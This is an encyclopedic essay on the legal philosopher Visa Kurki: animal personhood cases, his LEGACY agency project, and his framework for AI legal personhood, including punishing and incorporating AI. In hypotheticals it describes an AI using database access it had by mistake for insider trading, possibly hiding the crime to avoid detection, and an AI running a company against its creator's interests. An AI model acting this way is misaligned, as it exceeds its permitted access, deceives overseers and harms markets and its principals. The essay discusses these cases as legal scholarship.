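Kurki suggests telling the judge that animals already have some rights and asking "whether certain animals should receive the right to personal freedom". A victory would add one right to those the animal already has. In *Legal Personhood and Animal Rights*, a student presentation on the article, Augustin notes that Kurki considers the campaigners' work extremely important for raising awareness.

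His advice is hard to follow when a statute uses the word "person". In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court refused to apply habeas corpus to five elderly elephants at a zoo. It held that the state's statute covers only persons and excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" they are. A lawyer in Colorado therefore cannot avoid the word "person" by talking about rights. She could still argue that an elephant should count as a person for this one purpose, which is close to what Kurki wrote about the chimpanzee Tommy in 2019. A ruling on those terms would have narrower consequences, though a judge might still worry about which animal would come next.

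American lawyers have also used Kurki's work to argue on behalf of animals. The Center for Animal Law Studies' *Commodity, Irreplaceable Property, or Subject of Rights*, which introduces a talk by Kurki, counts four American animal personhood cases that cite him. They include New York cases in which Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, filed amicus briefs (submissions from a non-party) supporting the Nonhuman Rights Project. Tribe cited the 2015 working paper version of *Why Things Can Hold Rights* in briefs for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. In 2020 he cited the paper and Kurki's 2019 book in a brief for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo.

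Tribe (2020), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Laurence H. Tribe in Support of Petitioner-Appellant*, criticizes the 2014 ruling against Tommy, which required that a person be able to bear duties. He uses Kurki's argument from the interest and will theories to show that neither theory supports this requirement. He adds that the court itself had acknowledged that New York's legislature gives animals significant protection.

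The court had foreseen the objection that infants cannot bear duties either. In a footnote it conceded that some human beings are less able to bear duties than others, but said that human beings collectively have this ability. Tribe quotes Kurki's answer that this is "irrelevant for the conceptual point", since the infant herself still bears none. Tribe also cites the 2019 book for the more controversial suggestion that animals might be able to bear duties, since punishment can teach an animal to avoid certain behaviour.

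These arguments work well against the 2014 ruling, but they only remove a reason for refusing habeas corpus and do not show that an elephant should go free. Tribe acknowledges this when he writes that courts in such cases decide how the law should treat a being, and do not merely describe it. Judges can also refuse for other reasons. When a second New York appeals court heard the cases of Tommy and Kiko in 2017, it answered the point about infants by saying that infants are still members of the human community. Kurki's analysis of duties does not refute the view that only humans can be persons.

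In January 2025 Kurki recommended Raffael Fasel's book *More Equal Than Others* on Bluesky, but worried that Fasel's "Species Membership Approach" could legitimise the argument that animals cannot bear duties and therefore should not hold rights.

Happy lost in New York's highest court in 2022, with two judges dissenting. Prall (2025) argues that the Bundle Theory makes a difference in her case, and that basic rights for animals come before legal personhood, which is the order Kurki recommends. But Tribe had asked the court to recognise Happy as a person for the purposes of habeas corpus. The court refused even though this request was narrower than full personhood and it had the case against the duty test before it.

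### An agency turn in animal law

In lawsuits like Happy's, humans decide what to ask for and the animal has no say. Kurki and Paulina Siemieniec question this arrangement in *Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law* (2025). According to Queen's University in Canada, Siemieniec's work on the political agency of animals draws on her experience volunteering at a wildlife rehabilitation centre. The two argue that the law treats animals as passive, and that their legal representatives therefore regard them as voiceless and incompetent. Philosophers of animal ethics had already begun to study animals as political agents, and Kurki and Siemieniec ask legal scholars to do the same.

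The article distinguishes three standards for representing animals in decisions that affect them. For example, suppose a couple separates and both partners want to keep the dog.

- Under the Interest Representation Standard, the judge considers the dog's best interests, for example which partner has more time to walk it.
- Under the Listening Standard, the dog also has a voice. Someone might observe which partner it seeks out and report this to the judge as the dog's own input.
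- Under the Empowerment Standard, the dog makes a decision with legal effect. If it goes to one partner, that partner keeps it.

The right to be taken into account, which Tomasz Pietrzykowski proposed in 2017, would meet the first standard. The second requires people who can interpret animals reliably, and they may make mistakes. For example, a dog may run to one partner because he has sausages in his pocket. Humans still make the decision under both standards.

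The Empowerment Standard is a bigger departure, because it would give animals something like a competence, which in Kurki's earlier work dogs and infants lack. An adult who signs a contract knows that she is changing her legal position and intends to do so, whereas the dog only wants to be with someone. A sceptic could say that the dog decides nothing in law, because humans decided in advance what legal result its behaviour would have. A defender could reply that the dog need not understand the law, as long as its own preference settles where it lives. Kurki and Siemieniec ask scholars to reassess the assumption that animals are passive and to consider how far the law could move away from it, but they do not propose the Empowerment Standard for every decision.

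### LEGACY and the idea of Liberal Agency

The article on animals is one result of a larger project. Around 2021 Kurki told the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law that he was using philosophical work on group agents, such as criminal gangs and rock bands, to understand the law better. In 2023 he won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for "Agency in Law" (LEGACY), which runs from 2024 to 2028. The grant is worth €1,496,595, according to Research.fi's *Agency in Law*.

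Legal agency is the capacity to perform legally valid acts and to bear responsibility for what one does. Kurki uses the term Liberal Agency for the view, dominant in Western law since the nineteenth century, that agents are highly rational human individuals. Requiring agents to be highly rational excludes people with certain cognitive disabilities, and requiring them to be human excludes animals and AI systems. Requiring them to be individuals makes groups hard to fit in.

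Liberal Agency has never fully described the law, because companies have long made contracts and paid damages. Newer law also weakens it. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to treat disabled people as agents, and Kurki says international agreements require the same for children.

CORDIS's *Rethinking legal agency and challenging norms*, on the EU's database of research results, sets out LEGACY's three questions: how Liberal Agency became dominant in law, what challenges it faces today, and what theory can best explain how the idea of agency is changing. Kurki criticizes the existing debate as fragmented, with separate groups of scholars working on disability, animals and machines.

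The team has divided the work along these lines, according to the University of Helsinki's *People* page. Daniel Dodds Berger, who completed a doctorate in Frankfurt in 2024, is in charge of the historical part and studies how German philosophers and jurists developed the concept of legal agency in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Diana Mocanu, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the legal status of AI systems in the European Union, is in charge of artificial and group agency. Marcia Condoy Truyenque, a Peruvian lawyer and doctoral researcher, argues that many animals are legal agents, or could be if the law gave them powers. Kurki is to combine the parts into a single theory.

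A theory that extends agency to new beings also needs a limit on what counts as an agent. *Redefining Agency*, the University of Helsinki's announcement of a conference that LEGACY held in August 2025, starts from the difference between events that merely happen and intentional actions. Kurki does not regard rivers and storms as agents, as his analysis of the Whanganui River showed. A dog that scratches at a door, by contrast, is at least trying to get out. This distinction separates Kurki's interest in animal agency from the movement for the rights of nature, but it does not settle how much intention or understanding an agent needs in law.

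CORDIS's *Agency in Law* page lists four publications from the project. Three are Kurki's recent works on animals, and the fourth, *The Right to Concentrate* (2026), is about human beings. Kurki wrote it with the philosopher Kaisa Kärki, and it continues their 2023 paper on how the law already protects attention. The earlier paper compared a student sitting an exam, who needs others to leave her in peace, with a driver, who has a duty to stay attentive to the road.

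The abstract of the 2026 paper on PhilPeople defines the right to concentrate as a right against significant, nonconsensual interference with a task that requires concentration. Someone has the right when others have a duty not to distract her, intentionally or negligently, and when concentrating on the task is in her fundamental interests. The student would probably qualify if her career depended on the exam, while a man doing a crossword on a train would not. The definition follows the pattern of the interest theory, since it links a duty to the interests of the person it protects. It also bears on Liberal Agency, because a rational individual distracted by noise next door is less able to act rationally, so even the standard liberal agent depends on how other people behave.

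The general theory of agency, the project's most ambitious aim, is still to come.

### Recognition and service

*A Theory of Legal Personhood* has appeared in Spanish, and a Korean translation is in preparation. Kurki has been an editor of the Finnish law journal *Oikeus* and vice president of the Finnish Legal Philosophy Society. In 2024 the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters awarded him its €15,000 Prize for the Humanities, given each year to a researcher who has achieved international recognition early in their career. He is a member of Young Academy Finland for the 2022–2026 term.

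## What he has argued about artificial intelligence

Kurki offers a framework for the debate over legal personhood for AI, without campaigning for either side. He first set it out in *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* ("Can AI Be a Legal Subject?"), a 2018 article for *Lakimies*. He developed it in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the sixth chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), and extended it in the AI section of *Legal Personhood* (2023). The Finnish article separates the question of whether an AI can have some legal status from whether it should, and Kurki concentrates on the first.

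Kurki argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could be a legal person, and not merely by a fiction. He denies that a river can be one, but he thinks an AI could act in ways that a river cannot. He borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so best explains its behaviour. A drinks machine that takes a coin and delivers nothing fails the test, because a mechanical fault explains this better than an intention to cheat the customer. A company passes because its actions show its aims, even though it has no inner life.

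An AI could pass Kurki's test for agency in the same way. If it negotiates contracts by itself and normally keeps them, its business partners can rely on it, and Kurki does not think it needs to understand what a contract is. In 2018 he doubted that the algorithms then trading shares could do this, and he believed that no existing AI met any of his conditions. That judgement is now dated, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, and some can plan and act with little or no human oversight. Because the test is about behaviour, AI systems can come closer to passing it without anyone settling whether they are conscious.

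### Three contexts and the Robot Welfare Act

People who argue about AI personhood often have different problems in mind, which Kurki sorts into three contexts. The ultimate-value context concerns whether an AI matters for its own sake and so deserves some of the protection that a child receives. The responsibility context covers harm, including whether a self-driving car could itself be liable for an accident. The commercial context covers AI systems that buy, sell and make contracts, and in 2023 Kurki added the question of whether they could own copyrights and patents. The contexts overlap, since a car cannot pay damages unless it can own money.

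Each context calls for different incidents of legal personhood. An AI that could suffer but not manage its own affairs might be a purely passive legal person, like an infant. An AI without ultimate value could be a legal person only through duties or competences. A bank could therefore want its software to have the competence to make contracts even if no one believed that the software had feelings.

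Most arguments for AI personhood are of this practical kind. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that these arguments typically compare AI systems with companies. He says the law might recognise an AI as a person so that there is someone to blame when things go wrong, or someone to reward when they go right. Kurki points out that neither reason covers the ultimate-value context, where the question is who is morally entitled to personhood.

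Kurki invents a Robot Welfare Act to show that something can hold rights without being a legal person. In his example, people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature bans certain acts of gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots do have ultimate value, the interest theory implies that the Act gives them claim-rights. According to the Orthodox View, they are therefore legal persons. Kurki disagrees, as he does about animals, because people can still own the robots and switch them off. He thinks they would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

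The example assumes that the robots matter for their own sake. If they only appeared to feel pain, the act would protect them without giving them rights, whatever its wording. Kurki leaves the question of whether robots can matter in this way to moral philosophers, who disagree about it.

### Punishing a machine

Kurki argues that punishment could make sense for an AI that can take the law into account. In 1981 an industrial robot at a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a maintenance worker by pushing him against a machine. Punishing that robot would have been pointless because it could not take the law into account.

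His main example is an AI that trades shares in its own name and pursues profit regardless of the law. By mistake, it has access to the internal databases of the technology company that made it, so it learns about new products before the public does. Kurki suggests fining it the profit from any insider trading multiplied by some factor. If the AI expected to be caught one time in four, a fine of more than four times the profit would make the crime unprofitable on average. He thinks deterrence might work even better on AI systems than on people, because they may be able to calculate the costs and benefits precisely. The threat of being switched off could also deter an AI, even one with no interest in its own survival, because it could not pursue its goals while off.

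Kurki finds several problems with the alternative he calls the "angelic ideal," which is to build AI systems that never break the law. A programmer might refuse to follow the ideal, and an AI might misunderstand the law. Sometimes a breach is also better for everyone. He imagines a small hotel that moves a family of four to a comparable room across the road, at a discount, so that a family of twelve can stay together. The hotel has broken its contract, but both families are happy, and the designer of a booking AI might want it to do the same.

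It may also be impossible to tell whether an AI will obey. The Finnish legal scholar Mika Viljanen argued against addressing legal rules directly to algorithms, because nobody may understand how a neural network reaches its decisions. Kurki replies that punishment could solve part of this problem. This would work only if the network responds to penalties as intended, which its opacity makes hard to check. An AI that weighs the risk of getting caught might also try to hide the crime instead of avoiding it.

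Retributivists object that punishing an AI is not really punishment, because they hold that the purpose of punishment is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. The robot ethicist Peter Asaro has argued that robots probably cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody who can be held responsible, because the weapon cannot be punished. Kurki assumes that AI systems are not sentient and accepts that they may not be suitable objects of retribution, but he thinks that deterrence is enough to make punishing them meaningful.

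Even so, punishing a robot might not satisfy the public. The philosopher John Danaher warns of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to suffer for a wrong and may look for human scapegoats if punishing a robot does not meet this need. Kurki concedes that it might be necessary to punish a human as well. This weakens the practical case for punishing the AI, but it does not show that punishing it would be meaningless.

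Kurki also argues that someone who deliberately builds a criminal AI can be held responsible for its crimes. An owner who builds one by accident might benefit from the AI's own liability, because a robot willing to break the law could also harm its owner. Kurki compares this to the criminal liability of slaves in the American South, which protected slave owners as well as third parties.

A self-driving car could compensate people for the damage it causes if the law let it own property. Insurance could cover the same loss, as could a no-fault scheme, which pays victims even when nobody is to blame. Kurki mentions these alternatives in the 2023 book and does not argue that making the AI liable is better.

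### From tool to legal person

Scholars often say that the law could treat an AI in commerce as a tool, a representative or a legal person. Kurki thinks this division combines two things that can vary independently. One is separateness, which is how distinct the AI's legal platform is from its owner's. The other is independency, which is how far the AI can make legal decisions that nobody else can overrule. A teenage girl's platform, for example, can be separate from her father's even though she is not independent. In a country where minors can own property, his creditors cannot take her savings, but he can usually control how she spends them.

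In 2018 and 2019 Kurki presented these two dimensions as a grid, with three levels for each. In 2023 he divided independency in two, so that the grid also covered responsibility for harm.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | The AI has no platform of its own | Its platform is partly separate, and the owner can end the arrangement | Its platform is completely separate, and nobody can end the arrangement |
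| Independency of competences | The law treats the AI's transactions as the owner's | Someone can, for example, cancel its contracts afterwards | Nobody can interfere with its transactions |
| Independency of responsibility (added in 2023) | The law treats the AI's acts as the owner's | The AI is responsible in some cases | The AI is responsible in virtually all cases |

Kurki applies the first two dimensions to a bank that uses an AI to trade shares. At present the AI is a tool. It trades too fast for anyone to supervise each deal, but every deal is in the bank's name. If the AI makes a terrible trade, the bank bears the loss, though the bank may be able to sue the designer. The AI has no platform or competences of its own and is not a legal person.

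The bank could instead treat the AI as its representative and limit the AI's authority, for example to trades below a certain sum. The bank would still bear losses on trades within the limit, but a larger trade might not bind the bank, and the other party could be left with the loss. The law could also make the AI liable to that party for exceeding its authority, but the AI would then need property to pay with. The AI would have a few incidents of personhood, but Kurki would not yet call it a separate legal person.

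Next, suppose the bank sets up a subsidiary and puts the AI in charge. If the trades go badly, the subsidiary covers the losses until its money runs out, and its creditors bear the rest. The bank loses only what it has put in. The AI is still dependent if a board can cancel large trades, but it is independent if the bank stays out of the AI's decisions altogether, even though the bank can close the subsidiary whenever it likes.

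Kurki compares this arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and trade with. The master could take the fund back at any time and was liable for the slave's debts only up to its value. Kurki likewise sees the subsidiary as an extension of the bank's personhood and does not regard the AI as a legal person in its own right. Under the Orthodox View, the AI would be one, since it can decide whether to sue over a debt and has duties distinct from the bank's.

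The last step comes from Shawn Bayern, an American law professor. He argued in 2015 that existing US law might let someone create a limited liability company, write an agreement that leaves all its decisions to an AI, and then withdraw. A model statute allows such a company to exist without members for up to ninety days, and Bayern thinks the founders can waive this limit. Kurki does not examine whether Bayern is right about the law, but he accepts that the AI would be a legal person if the scheme worked. If the bank did this, it could no longer overrule the AI or close the company. The company would have no owner, and losses would fall on its assets and then on its creditors.

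Even if nobody could cancel the AI's trades, the law might blame its programmers when the AI manipulated the market. An AI can be independent in making contracts and have little or no responsibility of its own, a combination the earlier grid could not show.

### Whose claim-rights?

Bayern's company creates a problem for Kurki's theory. If a customer owes the company $5,000, someone must hold the claim-right to the money, but the AI lacks the ultimate value that Kurki normally requires of a right-holder. He answers that the AI holds the right as an administrator. He imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference. An AI could take over the board's role and represent the same human purpose. If a newer model replaced it after five years,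 the old AI would no longer hold any claim-rights.

But an AI might stop serving the purpose people gave it. Kurki imagines that a programming error makes it run the company in a way that harms its creator and everyone else, yet the arrangement continues. He would still classify the AI as a legal person, because otherwise people who had signed contracts with the company would owe their duties to nobody. However, he warns that the legal system would probably make a moral error by giving such an AI the protections of personhood.

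This is the weakest part of his account. He denies that a statute can give a river claim-rights, yet here the AI holds them mainly because the legal system recognises its contracts. Kurki can answer that a river has human administrators to whom the rights can be attributed, whereas this company has no humans left. But a critic might conclude that nobody holds the rights and that the law should not recognise the contracts.

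### Sophia, delivery robots and David Gunkel

The philosopher David Gunkel holds that an AI becomes a legal person if a legal authority, such as a legislature or a court, decides that it is one. This is a version of the Anything-Goes View. He also argues that Virginia has already given rights to robots. A statute there provides that a small delivery robot on a pavement has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and Gunkel takes this literally.

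Kurki reads the statute as legal shorthand. He cites Hans Kelsen's example of a law that treats goods as accepted if the receiver does not return them in time. Such a law applies the rules for accepted goods without claiming that the receiver really accepted them. Virginia's legislature may likewise have found it easier to refer to the rules for pedestrians than to write them out again for robots. Kurki adds that Virginia law also mentions the rights of bicycles, which few people would take literally.

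He leaves open whether the robots might have rights, since this would require a longer discussion of theories of rights. Even if they did, he would not call them legal persons, because they lack almost all the other incidents. If a driver ran over a delivery robot, the compensation would presumably go to its owner. Gunkel could accept this and still insist that the robots have the rights the statute gives them. He and Kurki would then disagree about whether a right needs a holder whose interests it protects, which the wording of the statute cannot settle.

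Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, is an easier case. Saudi Arabia supposedly made it a citizen, but Kurki found no evidence that this had any legal effect and called it "nothing more than a marketing stunt". Someone who shared Gunkel's general view could still agree with Kurki if the Saudi authorities never made a real legal decision about Sophia's status.

Kurki had already disagreed with Gunkel in a footnote to the 2019 chapter. Gunkel treats whether robots can have rights as a factual question and whether they should have them as a moral one. Kurki replies that both are moral questions, though a robot that can have rights need not be given any. One can therefore use his grid without taking a moral position, but deciding whether an AI could be a passive legal person requires a moral view about what has value for its own sake.

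### Newer work and the law in 2026

Diana Mocanu had built on the Bundle Theory before LEGACY began. In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022), she applies it to *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law that some scholars have proposed for AI. The two fit together well because an AI with partial capacity would have only some of a person's rights and duties. Her "Degrees of AI Personhood" takes its title from the same idea of degrees.

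Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor offer a rival account in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*. They too speak of bundles of rights and duties, but present legal personality as the doctrinal category that holds the bundles together. They ask what qualifies an entity for this category, what follows from belonging to it and what justifies linking the two, questions Kurki cites in the 2023 book. In a later survey, *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor argue that the debate about AI depends partly on whether people start from a "singularist" or a "clustered" theory of personhood. Kurki's theory is clustered. In a talk for the University of Victoria in November 2023, he argued that many people discussing AI still take the Orthodox View for granted.

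Kurki's interest has since moved towards agency. In *Defining legal agency*, a University of Helsinki article written after LEGACY's conference in August 2025, he says that the project is looking at responsibility and at whether an AI could become a full legal representative, rather than focusing on whether AI should have self-determination. He can currently appoint a person to sign agreements for him, and he asks whether an AI could do this in future. He also asks whether the law should let an AI act independently on the stock exchange, much like in his example of the bank.

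The University of Helsinki's *Workshops* page lists a two-day workshop on AI personhood, agency and responsibility that the project held in Helsinki in September 2025. The project's *Seminar on Agency* scheduled a talk for May 2026 on the legal capacity of people who act through neurotechnology. Kurki raised a similar problem at the end of the 2018 article, where he asked who would be responsible if an artificial limb misread its wearer's signal.

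AI systems are still not legal persons in 2026, but Javier Milei's government has sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would give legal status to companies run entirely by AI (Pollio, *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’*, 2026). The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it unprecedented worldwide. Such a company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

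The promoter's liability greatly affects where the company falls on Kurki's grid. If creditors can pursue the promoter for the company's debts, its platform is less separate than the bank subsidiary's, and much less separate than that of Bayern's company. Daniel Bensusán, an opposition senator, still fears that nobody would answer for the harm such companies cause, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). His objection would be much stronger if Congress removed the promoter from the bill.

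In a similar private project, Brensing (2026) proposes AI personhood through ordinary limited companies in the EU and is developing a pilot. Brensing cites Kurki on the legal divide between subjects and objects. If human shareholders can dissolve these companies at will, Kurki's comparison with the *peculium* would also apply here.
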